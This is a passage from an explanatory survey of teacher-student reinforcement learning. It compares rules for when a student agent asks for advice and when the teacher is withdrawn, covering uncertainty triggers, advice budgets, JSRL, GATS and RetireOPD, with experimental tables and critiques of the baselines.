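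When a student is equally uncertain about both actions, its uncertainty does not make it more likely to follow the teacher, because the two uncertainties cancel. CCGE therefore does not turn to the teacher in every unfamiliar state. Dividing by the Q-value is also a problem when that value is close to zero or negative. In a task with a penalty for every step, a negative Q-value would reverse the sign of k, so the student would be less likely to follow a promising suggestion from the teacher.

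Tai and colleagues tried two measures of uncertainty. The *implicit* measure is the variance between the two critics that their learning algorithm already trains. The *explicit* measure is an extra output that predicts the critic's future errors. An error is the gap between the predicted value of an action and the value implied by the next reward and the next state. The extra output estimates the square root of the discounted sum of squared errors from the current step onwards. In theory, this isolates epistemic uncertainty if each error is averaged over everything that could happen next. But the student sees only one outcome at a time, and Tai and colleagues acknowledge that randomness in the environment then inflates the estimate.

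They trained students on four simulated walking and running tasks for a million steps, with 50 runs per configuration. Each task had two teachers, both generally weaker than a fully trained student. Teachers helped most with a four-legged robot called Ant. Without a teacher, Ant learned to stand still, which scored about 1,000, and needed roughly 300,000 more steps to discover walking. With a teacher that could mostly walk and scored 2,100, it learned to walk in about 15% of the steps the unaided student needed.

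The choice of teacher mattered far more than the choice of uncertainty measure. The implicit measure did slightly better on two tasks and worse on Ant. On the HalfCheetah running task, one teacher made the student perform better than an unaided student, and the other made it perform worse. On Ant, a student whose teacher had never got past a poor strategy learned slightly more slowly than it would have alone, because it kept going back to the teacher whenever it was uncertain. It still escaped the poor strategy at about the same time as an unaided student. Replacing the teacher with a copy of the student each time the student overtook it brought no meaningful improvement.

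On five tasks with sparse rewards, including opening a door with a robotic hand and flying a drone between waypoints, CCGE did best where the student had to explore widely. A more cautious method that learns partly from recorded demonstrations did better on two tasks with a narrow range of good actions. Jump-Start reinforcement learning, in which the teacher begins each attempt and the student finishes it, did poorly on all but one task. Tai and colleagues caution that this method may depend on a different underlying learning algorithm from the one they used. They also tested a version in which the teacher hands over after a random number of steps, so the result doesn't apply to versions that wait for the student to perform well. They did not compare CCGE with a fixed schedule that used the same amount of help. The experiments therefore show that a good teacher speeds up learning under this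 rule, but not whether uncertainty is a good guide to when the student needs help.

### Tracking advice instead of uncertainty

Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, object to the third premise. A student's uncertainty can be low because it has learned the task well or because it has settled into a poor routine. Convergence probably reflects good advice if the teacher has been present from the start, but a student that has already settled will ignore a teacher who arrives late. They also note that many students store their experience and learn from it later, so measured uncertainty can lag behind the latest advice. They did not test how much this lag matters.

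Their alternative, *advice novelty*, tracks which states the teacher has already advised on. It uses two networks with random starting weights. The first never changes. The second trains to reproduce the first one's output, but only on states where the student has just received advice. The gap between their outputs is therefore large in states unlike any advised before, and shrinks as advice accumulates. The student asks with this probability:

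probability of asking = gap / threshold (at most 1)

Ilhan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.001 in their gridworld, so a gap of 0.0005 gives a 50% chance of a request. The student's own practice does not affect the gap, so a student that has converged on a bad strategy will still consult a new teacher. The second network trains on one state at a time and partly forgets older ones, so the student occasionally asks about them again.

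In the gridworld, the student received a reward only if it reached the goal within 50 steps. Students without a teacher usually failed to learn the task. Ilhan and colleagues let a teacher that knew the shortest path join after 25,000 of 100,000 training steps. Students that asked for advice when uncertain failed to learn from the teacher, as did students that asked in states they had not visited before. Students using advice novelty, which asked in states where they had not yet received advice, learned the task with a budget of either 5,000 or 50,000 requests.

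An uncertainty trigger did work when the teacher was available from the start. With a budget of 50,000 requests, students that used early advising spent so much of training following the teacher that their performance collapsed. Students that asked when uncertain did not use up the budget, and they performed only slightly worse than with 5,000 requests.

Ilhan and colleagues then compared the rules on five simplified Atari games, with the teacher present for all 1.5 million steps. The table shows how far each rule's final score was above or below early advising's, averaged over the games.

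| Rule | Budget of 50,000 | Budget of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | −35.0% | −33.0% |
| Random times | +5.6% | +15.9% |
| When uncertain | +9.7% | +12.1% |
| In states new to the student | +17.0% | +10.8% |
| Advice novelty | +20.3% | +17.1% |

Much of the advantage of asking when uncertain comes from one game, Breakout, where early advising did badly, perhaps because the student wasted its requests while waiting for the ball to come back. Without Breakout, the advantage falls from 9.7% to about 1% with the smaller budget, which agrees with the near tie that Sahir and colleagues found. Advice novelty keeps an advantage of about 10%, mostly from the game Seaquest.

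Advice novelty ignores the student's own progress, so a student that has mastered a state alone will still ask about it if the teacher has never advised there. When the budget rose from 50,000 to 250,000, students using advice novelty had lower average scores over all of training in all five games. Students that asked when uncertain coped better with the larger budget, and in three games their average scores were significantly higher than those of students using advice novelty. Advice novelty therefore removes the weakness that the late-teacher experiment revealed in uncertainty triggers, but it no longer ties withdrawal to competence.

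### Commitment and cooldown periods

A trigger checked at every step can also pass control back and forth too quickly. Suppose a car approaches a junction and the student driving it becomes uncertain. The teacher brakes for one step, the uncertainty drops below the threshold, and the student accelerates again. The student never experiences a complete stop, so it can't learn what stopping would have achieved.

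*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) adds two timers to prevent this. Once the student asks for help, the teacher keeps control for a fixed number of steps, called the *commitment period*. During the *cooldown period* that follows, the student cannot ask again. The student controlled a simulated car's speed at junctions without traffic lights. The teacher was the simulator's traffic program, which had access to the position of every vehicle, including those hidden from the student.

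The student asked for advice when either its epistemic or its aleatoric uncertainty was high compared with recent values. Including aleatoric uncertainty was deliberate, because a blocked view is dangerous no matter how often the student has encountered one. But it also gives the student a reason to keep asking indefinitely, as with the robot on the wet patch.

The table shows success rates on junctions the student had not seen in training, at 75% and 100% of the simulator's maximum traffic. In every row with a teacher, advice was available for 50% of training.

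| Commitment and cooldown, in steps | Success in 75% traffic | Success in full traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 and 1 | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| 5 and 5 | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| 10 and 10 | 69.6% | 59.3% |
| 20 and 10 | 71.2% | 60.0% |
| 10 and 20 | 65.9% | 53.4% |

The teacher brought no clear benefit with one-step periods, but success was 6 to 8 points higher with five-step periods, even though both settings cap the teacher at about half of the steps while advice is available. This is one of the few comparisons where the timing of help varies more than the maximum amount. But each result comes from only three training runs, with standard deviations of about 3 to 10 points, so the ranking of the settings with longer periods may be due to chance.

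Abouelazm and colleagues use the one-step setting to represent earlier methods, including RCMP. It does not represent RCMP's gridworld experiment, where a request put the teacher in control until the end of the episode, a longer commitment than any in the table. As in CCGE, the choice of uncertainty measure made less difference. A second measure of epistemic uncertainty gave 72.6% and 57.8% with the five-step periods.

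The amount of access to the teacher mattered more. Extending it from 50% to 75% of training lowered success from 73.5% to 64.2% in the lighter traffic and from 60.7% to 47.1% in full traffic, worse than with no teacher. If the student had stopped asking as it became competent, the extra access should have made little difference. But the thresholds were percentiles of recent uncertainty, as in the Atari experiments of Sahir and colleagues, so requests did not tend strongly to decline. The best setting relied on a limit chosen in advance to withdraw the teacher in time.

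An early-stop rule undid most of the damage. During each commitment period, the student estimates the probability that its own action would be better than the teacher's, giving more weight to bad outcomes. It takes back control once this probability exceeds a threshold that falls with every step. A threshold that started at 0.9 and fell by 10% per step would be 0.53 after five steps. When the student had access to the teacher for 75% of training, the rule raised success from 64.2% to 72.1% in lighter traffic and from 47.1% to 59.3% in full traffic. With access for 50% of training, where the student was less dependent on the teacher, the rule lowered success slightly.

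## Advice budgets and the value of a single request

With an advice budget of 1,000, the student could get advice on each of its first 1,000 steps, on one step in ten for the first 10,000, or only when it is near the stairs. The budget limits how much help the student receives, and another rule determines when. As İlhan and colleagues note, the teacher, the student or both together can decide when to spend the budget.

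### Four spending rules

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) compared four rules for a teacher that watches the student but cannot see its internal workings.

| Rule | When the teacher advises | What the teacher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Early advising | On every step until the budget runs out | Nothing more |
| Importance advising | When the state's importance reaches a threshold | Its own Q-function |
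| Mistake correcting | When the state is important and the student has announced a wrong action | The student's announcements |
| Predictive advising | When the state is important and the teacher expects a wrong action | A model of the student's behavior |

They define importance with the teacher's Q-function:

importance of a state = Q-value of the best action − Q-value of the worst action

In the five-square example, when the robot is on the square beside the stairs, a step towards the door is worth 0.81 and a step towards the stairs is worth 0, so the square's importance is 0.81. The importance of the middle square, where the two actions are worth 0.9 and 0.73, is only 0.17 because the robot can still recover from a step in the wrong direction.

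Importance advising depends on which states the student visits, but not on how well it acts in them. A robot that has already learned to avoid the stairs would keep receiving advice near them until the budget ran out. Mistake correcting does depend on competence, since a student that no longer makes mistakes uses no more of the budget. However, the teacher still has to work out the right action in every important state to check the student's choice, so the rule saves advice without saving much of the teacher's time. Predictive advising trains a classifier after each episode on the student's recent moves, so the student doesn't have to announce its intended actions.

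### Spending ten requests

Suppose the robot has to cross a larger room. The best route takes 20 steps, and steps 12 and 13 pass the stairs, where a wrong move ends the attempt. The teacher can give advice ten times.

Under early advising, the teacher uses the whole budget on steps 1 to 10 of the first crossing and has no advice left when the robot reaches the stairs. Under importance advising with a threshold of 0.5, the teacher advises only on steps 12 and 13. If the robot stays on the route, the budget lasts for five crossings.

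Importance advising is better if the robot can already cross open floor but tends to fall on the stairs. If it can't cross open floor, it will rarely reach the stairs, and the advice saved for them will be of little use.

Consecutive advice can also be worth more than scattered advice. In the gridworld of Ilhan and colleagues, early advising with 5,000 requests worked reasonably well. A student that asked on about half of its steps until it had used the same number of requests did no better than one with no teacher, because it could not follow the teacher long enough at a time to reach the goal reliably.

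### Pac-Man and Mountain Car

Torrey and Taylor tested their rules in the arcade game Pac-Man and in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The teachers were programs that had already learned the task. They could give advice 1,000 times in Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and 100 times in Mountain Car. Torrey and Taylor measured how well students performed without the teacher at regular intervals, in at least 30 runs per rule.

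Even these small budgets sped up learning. Importance advising differed significantly from early advising in eight of the ten reported teacher-student pairings, and it usually had a small advantage. Mistake correcting generally worked best. Predictive advising did nearly as well where the teacher predicted the student's moves accurately, but it did slightly worse than importance advising in a Pac-Man pairing where only 61% of predictions were right.

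The best timing for advice depended on the student. Pac-Man students with a simple description of the game, which limited them to about 2,600 points, did best when the teacher gave most of its advice in the first 10 games. Students with a better description could reach 3,800 points, and early advising did not help them significantly. When their teacher was equally capable, the best versions of importance advising, predictive advising and mistake correcting spread the budget over 20, 60 and 100 games, respectively.

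The comparison gave an advantage to the rules with a threshold, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, while early advising has nothing to tune. Importance advising with a threshold of zero is the same as early advising, so if the thresholds tried include low ones, its best result is unlikely to be worse than early advising's.

Early advising is also harder to beat when the student uses a neural network. These students learn partly from their own value estimates, which are poor at first. According to *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), early advice leads to rewards that make those estimates more stable, so early experience has far more influence than later experience.

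A more recent experiment also suggests that advice on a few important states can be enough. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, trained a student to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. Before training, a program with complete knowledge of the lake advised it either on every square or only on the 20% that were holes or the goal. Over 10,000 attempts, the student collected about 9,900 points in both cases, against 698 without advice. But the experiment did not include advice on a random 20% of squares, so it does not show how much the choice of squares mattered.

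### Why uncertainty is not the value of asking

Importance advising uses the teacher's knowledge of how much each decision matters. A student that decides for itself when to ask needs another measure, usually uncertainty. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) argue that uncertainty is the wrong measure, because a request is useful only if the answer could improve what the student does.

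Suppose the robot enters a corner for the first time. Three networks predict values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for a step towards the door and 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 for a step towards the stairs. The values for the door vary widely, but all three networks rate it above the stairs, so asking for advice would probably not change what the robot does. An uncertainty trigger such as RCMP's might still prompt a request.

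Now suppose the robot comes to a fork that it passes on every crossing. The networks predict 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74 for going left of the sofa, and 0.74, 0.71 and 0.71 for going right. Their predictions are close together, so an uncertainty trigger would probably not prompt a request. But the first network predicts a higher value for going right and the other two for going left, and a correct answer could improve every later crossing.

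Shihab and colleagues give a formula for the second kind of case, in which the same situation keeps coming back and the student can reuse the answer:

value of a request ≥ η × m × (g − ε) − price

Here η is the probability of a useful answer, m is the number of times the student uses it, g is the loss from the student's usual action, and ε is the loss that remains after advice. If the robot loses 0.02 per crossing by taking the wrong side of the sofa, and an answer that is right 80% of the time removes this loss for 200 crossings, the request is worth at least 0.8 × 200 × 0.02 = 3.2, minus the penalty for asking. In the unfamiliar corner g is zero, so the request has no value but still incurs the penalty.

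The value of a request also depends on which teacher answers it. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that in Pac-Man with a limited advice budget, an engineer choosing a teacher should consider both its average score and how much its scores vary relative to that average.

### When a request is worth its price

The expected gain from a request is

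expected gain = expected return if the student asks − expected return if it does not

The student has to estimate the value of a request before it receives the answer. It predicts which answers the teacher might give, works out what it would do after each one, and averages the results. Answers that it would reject or could not read count as no improvement.

Suppose the robot expects a return of 0.50 from its own choice of action. It estimates a 60% chance that the teacher will suggest an action worth 0.60. Otherwise the teacher will agree with the robot or give an unreadable answer, and the expected return will still be 0.50. The expected return after asking is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.56, so the expected gain is 0.06.

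That estimate may be too high, so Shihab and colleagues subtract a margin of error:

ask if estimated gain − margin ≥ price, and some budget remains

With a margin of 0.02, the cautious estimate is 0.04. The robot would ask at a price of 0.03 but not at 0.05.

If the estimate is never wrong by more than the margin, the student never makes a request that is worth less than its price. It may miss some worthwhile requests, but each of those is worth less than its price plus twice the margin. This guarantee covers only the immediate decision, not how an answer affects later learning or whether the student would gain more by saving the request.

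The student runs a separate check, the "certificate" in the method's name, before following an answer. The student compares a pessimistic estimate of the suggested action's value with the most optimistic estimate for any action, and ignores the suggestion if the first falls too far below the second.

### The BabyAI experiment

Shihab and colleagues tested the method on two BabyAI tasks, in which a student has to reach a named object in a simulated room. The teachers were two Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each run lasted 60 episodes of at most 64 steps, with a budget of 60 requests per episode. The researchers repeated every configuration with 20 random seeds, and students with the same seed began from the same partly trained network.

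The table shows average returns and total requests per run with the smaller teacher.

| Rule | GoToObj return | GoToObj requests | GoToLocal return | GoToLocal requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Ask if estimated gain exceeds price | 0.117 | 139 | 0.107 | 156 |
| Same, with margin of error | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

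On GoToObj, the rule with a margin improved on never asking by 0.029 (95% confidence interval ±0.016). With the larger teacher, it gained 0.030 ± 0.015 and made 82 requests. On GoToLocal, it gave no detectable benefit with either teacher.

Always asking was significantly worse than never asking on both tasks. The language models often suggested poor actions, and the student carried them out at almost every step instead of using its own improving policy. The uncertainty-only rule had nearly the same problem in earlier runs with 10 seeds, because the student's uncertainty was above the threshold in almost every state. The student made about 3,400 requests and scored 0.071 on GoToObj, against 0.188 for a student that never asked. In the 20-seed runs, the student asked less often under this rule, but still about seven times as often on GoToObj as under the rule with a margin, and the uncertainty-only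 rule did not improve its performance on either task.

### The same number of requests at different times

The student made far fewer requests under the rule with a margin than when it always asked, so the results above do not show whether it asked at good moments or just avoided asking too often. Comparing the rules at an equal budget can separate these explanations. With an adaptive rule, the engineer knows the total amount of help only after the run, so the adaptive student has to train first to set the budget.

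For each seed, Shihab and colleagues counted the adaptive student's requests. They then trained one student that made the same number of requests at the start of training and another that made them at random times. The three students had the same teacher, starting network and training time, so the only planned difference was when they asked. The table shows how much better the adaptive student did, with 95% confidence intervals.

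| Task and teacher | Requests | Advantage over random times | Advantage over early requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj, 1.5 billion | 87 | 0.019 ± 0.018 | 0.010 ± 0.018 |
| GoToObj, 7 billion | 100 | 0.003 ± 0.017 | 0.009 ± 0.017 |
| GoToLocal, 1.5 billion | 60 | −0.014 ± 0.023 | 0.001 ± 0.022 |
| GoToLocal, 7 billion | 55 | −0.012 ± 0.024 | −0.003 ± 0.018 |

The adaptive rule beat random timing in only one of the four settings and was indistinguishable from early advising in all four. In a separate set of runs, early advising with a matched budget beat never asking on GoToObj, by 0.024 with the smaller teacher and 0.027 with the larger. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a modest amount of early advice.

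The comparison could be too imprecise to detect a real advantage for the adaptive rule. On GoToObj with the smaller teacher, the interval includes advantages of up to 0.028 over early advising, almost as much as the rule's whole gain over never asking. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many seeds.

Matching the budgets exactly was also difficult. In the first version of the test, the student that asked at random times made about 10% fewer requests than intended, because some episodes ended before it had used the requests allotted to them. The adaptive rule appeared to beat random timing by 0.022 on GoToObj with the larger teacher. In new runs that carried unused requests forward, the advantage fell to 0.003, although some of that drop may be due to chance.

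Early advising took its budget from the adaptive rule, but in practice an engineer would have to guess it. Shihab and colleagues tried fixed budgets of 25 to 150 early requests on five BabyAI tasks, and the best budget varied from task to task. When they chose the budget that did best on four tasks and applied it to the fifth, its return was on average 0.0078 below that of the best fixed budget for the fifth task. The adaptive rule's return was 0.0006 above that of the best fixed budget with the smaller teacher and 0.0017 below it with the larger. These differences have no confidence intervals, but they suggest that the rule can find a reasonable amount of advice without a separate search for each task.

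The adaptive student did not reliably recognize when advice was useless. It made about 60 requests on GoToLocal, where advice brought no benefit. In a small test on a different grid task, a student without advice scored 0.75, and the adaptive student made 90 requests to reach the same score. An engineer can reduce unneeded requests by raising the penalty for each one. On GoToObj, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.05 cut requests from about four per episode to none.

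The method's short horizon may explain why it chose when to request advice no better than a simple schedule did. It estimated returns over the next six steps, but much of the value of early advice probably comes from its effect on later learning. The student also judged each suggestion by its own value estimates, which already covered all seven possible actions, so a suggestion added little that it could use. Shihab and colleagues also tested the method on a simpler task, where they could calculate the exact gain from each request and the teacher was always right. There it achieved 47% of the possible improvement with 0.12 requests per episode.

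Few earlier experiments could separate the effect of the amount of advice from the effect of its timing. Many compare an adaptive rule only with no teacher. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, a student that asked for advice when uncertain learned to stack blocks better than one without advice, but any rule that supplied useful advice might have done the same. Other experiments set the same cap on advice for every rule, but the amount used can still differ because students that ask when uncertain may not reach the cap, as happened in the gridworld of Ilhan and colleagues. An experiment on GATS, which withdraws the teacher once measured performance reaches a threshold, includes a schedule that withdraws the teacher at the same step.

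### How accurate the margin of error was

The guarantee against wasteful requests depends on the margin, so Shihab and colleagues tested it. They copied the simulator at a given moment and ran one copy with a request and the other without. The difference in return measured the actual gain, which they compared with the student's estimate. They set the margin so that it should cover the estimate's error in 90% of cases.

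The margin covered 81% of all cases, but only 47% of those in which the student expected a positive gain, the only cases in which it might ask for advice. In more than half of all cases, the teacher would have suggested the action the student already preferred. The gain was then zero and easy to predict, so these cases made the margin look more accurate than it was when the student might ask. The robot that was calibrated on average but misjudged the cluttered side of the room had the same problem.

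Shihab and colleagues then calculated separate margins for cases with and without an expected gain. Coverage of the cases with an expected gain rose from 47% to 85%, still short of the 90% target. In the worst subgroups, it was only 30% to 43%. The student's return did not detectably change.

Even this audit was a limited test of advice from a language model. The student's training was paused and the advice almost never changed its decisions, so the margins were identical for both teachers. A larger margin of 2.14 met the conditions of the guarantee, but it was far more than a request could gain on these tasks, and a student that used it never asked for advice.

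## Withdrawal when measured performance reaches a threshold

A *performance trigger* uses the student's results instead of the student's own estimates. It withdraws the teacher when a measurement such as success rate, average reward or the number of interventions reaches a threshold. Measuring a success rate takes many attempts, so most performance triggers apply to the whole task. They also need a way to separate the student's contribution to a result from the teacher's.

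### Jump-Start reinforcement learning

In Jump-Start reinforcement learning (JSRL), the teacher starts each attempt and the student finishes it. Suppose a robot's best route across a room takes 20 steps. The teacher first leads the robot through 18 of them, and the robot has to find the last two. Once it can, the teacher stops after 16 steps, then after 14, and so on until the robot crosses the whole room alone.

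This helps most when reward is sparse. If the robot has two options at every step and one wrong move ends the attempt, moving at random completes 20 steps about once in a million attempts, but completes the last two once in four. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this for a simplified form of the method. Without a teacher, the number of samples that a simple exploration method needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With a teacher, it grows only polynomially, provided that the teacher reaches the situations that the best policy would reach, even if it acts badly once there.

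Later work sometimes leaves out what shortens the teacher's share. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, describe JSRL as shortening it across the stages of a curriculum, and their own method shortens it on a linear schedule that depends only on the number of training iterations. But the original method uses a competence trigger:

1. The engineer measures how many steps the teacher needs on average to complete the task, and divides that number into stages.
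2. In each attempt, the teacher acts for the number of steps that the current stage allows. The student then acts until the attempt ends.
3. The engineer regularly tests the teacher and student together. When their combined performance reaches a threshold, the next stage begins and the teacher's share gets shorter.

In their experiments, Uchendu and colleagues loosened the third step. They tested performance every 1,000 or 10,000 training steps, depending on the task, and moved to the next stage when the moving average of the results rose over a few tests.

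The two versions can give different results. A student that improves from 5% to 8% has a rising average but may be far below any reasonable threshold. A threshold can also be impossible to reach, because the combined score includes the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher falls down the stairs in 30% of attempts before it hands over, the combined success rate can't exceed 70%, so a threshold of 80% would keep the teacher in place however good the student became, whereas a rising average could still trigger withdrawal.

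Uchendu and colleagues also varied how many tests went into the average and how much tolerance the trigger had. They concluded that more tolerance lowers the final score because the student moves on before it has mastered a stage. Averaged over three settings, scores were about 70 with either no tolerance or 5% tolerance, and about 54 with 15%. However, each setting had only one training run, and scores with the same tolerance differed by up to 29 points.

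The main comparison was much larger, with 20 runs per task. A simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through six mazes. The teacher was a policy trained on recorded data, and Uchendu and colleagues varied the amount. In one version of JSRL, the teacher handed over control after a random number of steps in each attempt. The table shows average scores across the mazes.

| Recorded steps | Ordinary fine-tuning, no teacher | Random handover | Performance trigger |
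|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.8 | 16.8 | 29.6 |
| 100,000 | 26.5 | 56.3 | 69.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 83.6 |

With 100,000 recorded steps, random handover achieved 70% of the trigger's improvement. In a simulated grasping task, the trigger sped up early learning, but both versions finished at about the same level. With 10,000 recorded steps of a robotic hand opening a door, random handover scored 22.3 and the trigger scored 4.3. Uchendu and colleagues suggest that most of JSRL's benefit may come from the situations the teacher leads the student into, and less from their order.

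The comparison with random handover doesn't show whether it helps to wait for good performance before withdrawing the teacher. Random handover keeps the teacher involved throughout training, so the trigger's advantage in the mazes could come from withdrawing the teacher, regardless of when. A fairer baseline would reduce the teacher's share on a fixed schedule, at the same average rate as the trigger.

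### Choosing the threshold

In *EFGCL* (2026), external forces help a robot through jumps and flips, much as a coach supports a gymnast. The method reduces these forces in small steps, using a 60% threshold on the robot's success rate.

*Where to Start, How to Move* (2026) describes a trigger that can increase supervision as well as reduce it. A language model continues a recorded successful attempt from some point in the middle. After every 16 tries, the starting point moves earlier if at least 12 succeeded, moves later if at most one did, and otherwise stays the same. The middle range of 2 to 11 successes suits GRPO, which learns only from groups with both successes and failures.

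A threshold can be as hard to choose as the horizon of a schedule. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026), the student consults its teacher less often as its reward improves, and stops completely once the reward exceeds 3. The researchers needed training runs to find this threshold. They chose 3 because reward stayed around 2 in runs where the student was stuck, while students that got above 3 went on to learn reliably.

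### GATS: comparing the student with the teacher

If the teacher is a trained program, its success rate can serve as the threshold. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Guide, Then Let Go*. Their method, Gap-Adaptive Teacher Scheduling (GATS), combines GRPO with on-policy distillation. They trained language models on three sets of multi-step tasks: household chores in the text-based simulator ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop, and school science experiments in ScienceWorld. The teachers were smaller than the students but had already trained on the same tasks.

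Because the teacher acts only through an imitation loss, the student's success rate during training is its own. GATS uses that rate as follows:

1. The teacher's reference score is its average success rate over the last five updates of its own training.
2. Before each update, the student's score is its average success rate over the previous five updates, or as many as there have been.
3. The weight on the imitation loss is

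   λ = max(1 − student's score / teacher's score, 0)

4. When the student's score reaches the teacher's, the teacher leaves permanently and GRPO continues alone.

One of the teachers had a reference score of 0.74 on the household tasks. The table shows the weight for students of different ability.

| Student's average success rate | 0 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
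| λ | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0, and the teacher leaves |

The average smooths out lucky and unlucky batches, but it delays withdrawal. If a student's last five success rates were 0.66, 0.70, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.84, their average is exactly 0.74, so the teacher would be withdrawn at the next update, two updates after the student overtook it. The delay does little harm here because λ is close to zero by then.

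Huang and colleagues chose parity as the exit point after an experiment on the household tasks. They took eight checkpoints from different stages of a student's training and trained each for 15 more steps, once with GRPO alone and once with the teacher's help at a constant weight. The table shows how much the teacher changed the final success rate, in percentage points.

| Teacher's lead over the student | 41.3 | 31.7 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 9.6 | −0.8 | −4.0 | −9.9 |
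|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the teacher | +14.1 | +6.0 | +5.2 | +3.4 | +2.2 | −3.0 | −11.7 | −20.8 |

The teacher's help became less valuable as the student caught up, and harmful once the student was ahead. The effect changed from positive to negative somewhere between a teacher lead of 9.6 points and a deficit of 0.8. A straight line between those two results crosses zero at a lead of about 5 points, so it might be best to withdraw the teacher slightly before the student catches up. The experiment used only one teacher and one set of tasks, and Huang and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish a universally best threshold.

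The main experiments also showed that a student can stop improving at about its teacher's level. In three pairings of teacher and student, the teachers' average success rates were 40.9%, 40.9% and 50.8%. Students with a constant imitation weight finished at 39.1%, 40.9% and 51.2%, all within two percentage points of their teachers. Students trained with GRPO alone reached 53.0%, 61.9% and 53.0%, and students trained with GATS reached 64.8%, 66.3% and 64.7%.

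GATS also outperformed GRPO when Huang and colleagues counted the compute used to train and run the teacher. In the pairing with the larger teacher, with as much compute as 150 GRPO updates use, GATS had a training success rate of 84.9% on household tasks, compared with 71.9% for GRPO. It led by 13 points on shopping tasks and 18 on science tasks.

### GATS against fixed schedules

These results show that withdrawing the teacher helps, but a fixed schedule can also withdraw it. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher on linear, cosine and step schedules, changing only the imitation weight. The table gives success rates in percent, and N is the horizon, out of 150 updates. The first two rows come from the main experiments with the same teacher and student.

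| Schedule | Household | Shopping | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 63.0 | 61.2 | 38.0 | 54.1 |
| Constant weight | 55.2 | 61.2 | 18.5 | 45.0 |
| Step, N = 80 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 36.7 | 57.2 |
| Cosine, N = 80 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 44.0 | 62.2 |
| Linear, N = 80 | 77.9 | 68.8 | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| Linear, N = 60 | 76.3 | 68.5 | 45.1 | 63.3 |
| Linear, N = 40 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 29.7 | 59.6 |
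| Linear, N = 20 | 83.9 | 74.0 | 47.1 | 68.3 |
| Linear, same exit as GATS | 82.6 | 65.9 | 43.2 | 63.9 |
| GATS | 84.4 | 76.3 | 48.4 | 69.7 |

GATS had the highest score on every set of tasks, but the linear schedule with N = 20 was only 1.4 points behind on average and achieved about 90% of GATS's improvement over training with no teacher. An engineer who happened to choose N = 20 would have lost little by ignoring the student's performance.

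However, finding that schedule meant testing four linear horizons, which averaged between 59.6% and 68.3%. GATS got its result without that search, which is the clearest practical argument for the trigger. The trigger also adjusted to the task, withdrawing the teacher after 52 updates on household tasks and after 29 on shopping and science.

In the row with the same exit, which tests whether only the date of withdrawal matters, the linear weight reached zero at updates 52, 29 and 29, and the average was 5.8 points below GATS. Huang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from adapting the weight to the student's progress. The comparison matches the date of withdrawal but not the total amount of help. The linear schedule's weights add up to about 26 on household tasks and 14 on each of the other two, while GATS's total depends on how quickly the student improved. If the student improved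 slowly at first and quickly later, GATS would have given it more help than the linear schedule did before the same exit.

The schedules' results are also too irregular for the horizon alone to explain. On shopping, the schedule that ended at update 29 scored 65.9%, while schedules ending at 20 and 40 scored 74.0% and 75.0%. On science, the score fell 17 points when the end moved from 20 to 40, then rose 15 points when it moved to 60. There is no obvious reason why ending help at update 29 should be so much worse than ending it slightly earlier or later. More likely, two training runs with the same schedule can differ by several points.

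The experiment can't measure that variation. Each score is an average of three 128-episode evaluations of the same trained student, which reduces the luck in testing but not in training. Testing luck alone gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points for the difference between two averages in the table. GATS's lead over the best schedule is well within that margin. Its lead over the schedule with the same exit is outside it, but could still come from differences between training runs. Several training runs of each schedule would settle the question.

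### RetireOPD: two conditions for exit

A student could match its teacher's success rate and still have more to learn from it, or could stop benefiting before then. In *RetireOPD*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore use two measurements. They trained students with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on household and shopping tasks, again with GRPO and on-policy distillation. Each teacher was the same size as its student but also received written tips, such as "clean an object before putting it away". The student had to learn the resulting behavior without seeing the tips.

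Yu and colleagues first trained each teacher with reward to use the tips, because an untrained 7-billion-parameter model given the tips succeeded on only 23.4% of household tasks.

The imitation weight stays at 0.01 until the teacher leaves. Every five steps, the method checks two conditions:

1. The *discrepancy* between teacher and student has stopped shrinking. This is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to the student's tokens.
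2. The student's average success rate over the last two checks is at least 90% of the teacher's.

The teacher leaves at the first check where both are true. For the first condition, the method calculates

rebound = (current discrepancy − previous discrepancy) / current discrepancy

and requires a result of at least zero. If the discrepancy falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the rebound is −0.33 and the teacher stays. If it then rises to 0.16, the rebound is 0.06 and the first condition is met. The 3-billion-parameter teacher succeeded on 79.7% of household tasks, so its student needed an average of about 72% to meet the second.

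### Why a stalled discrepancy suggests conflict

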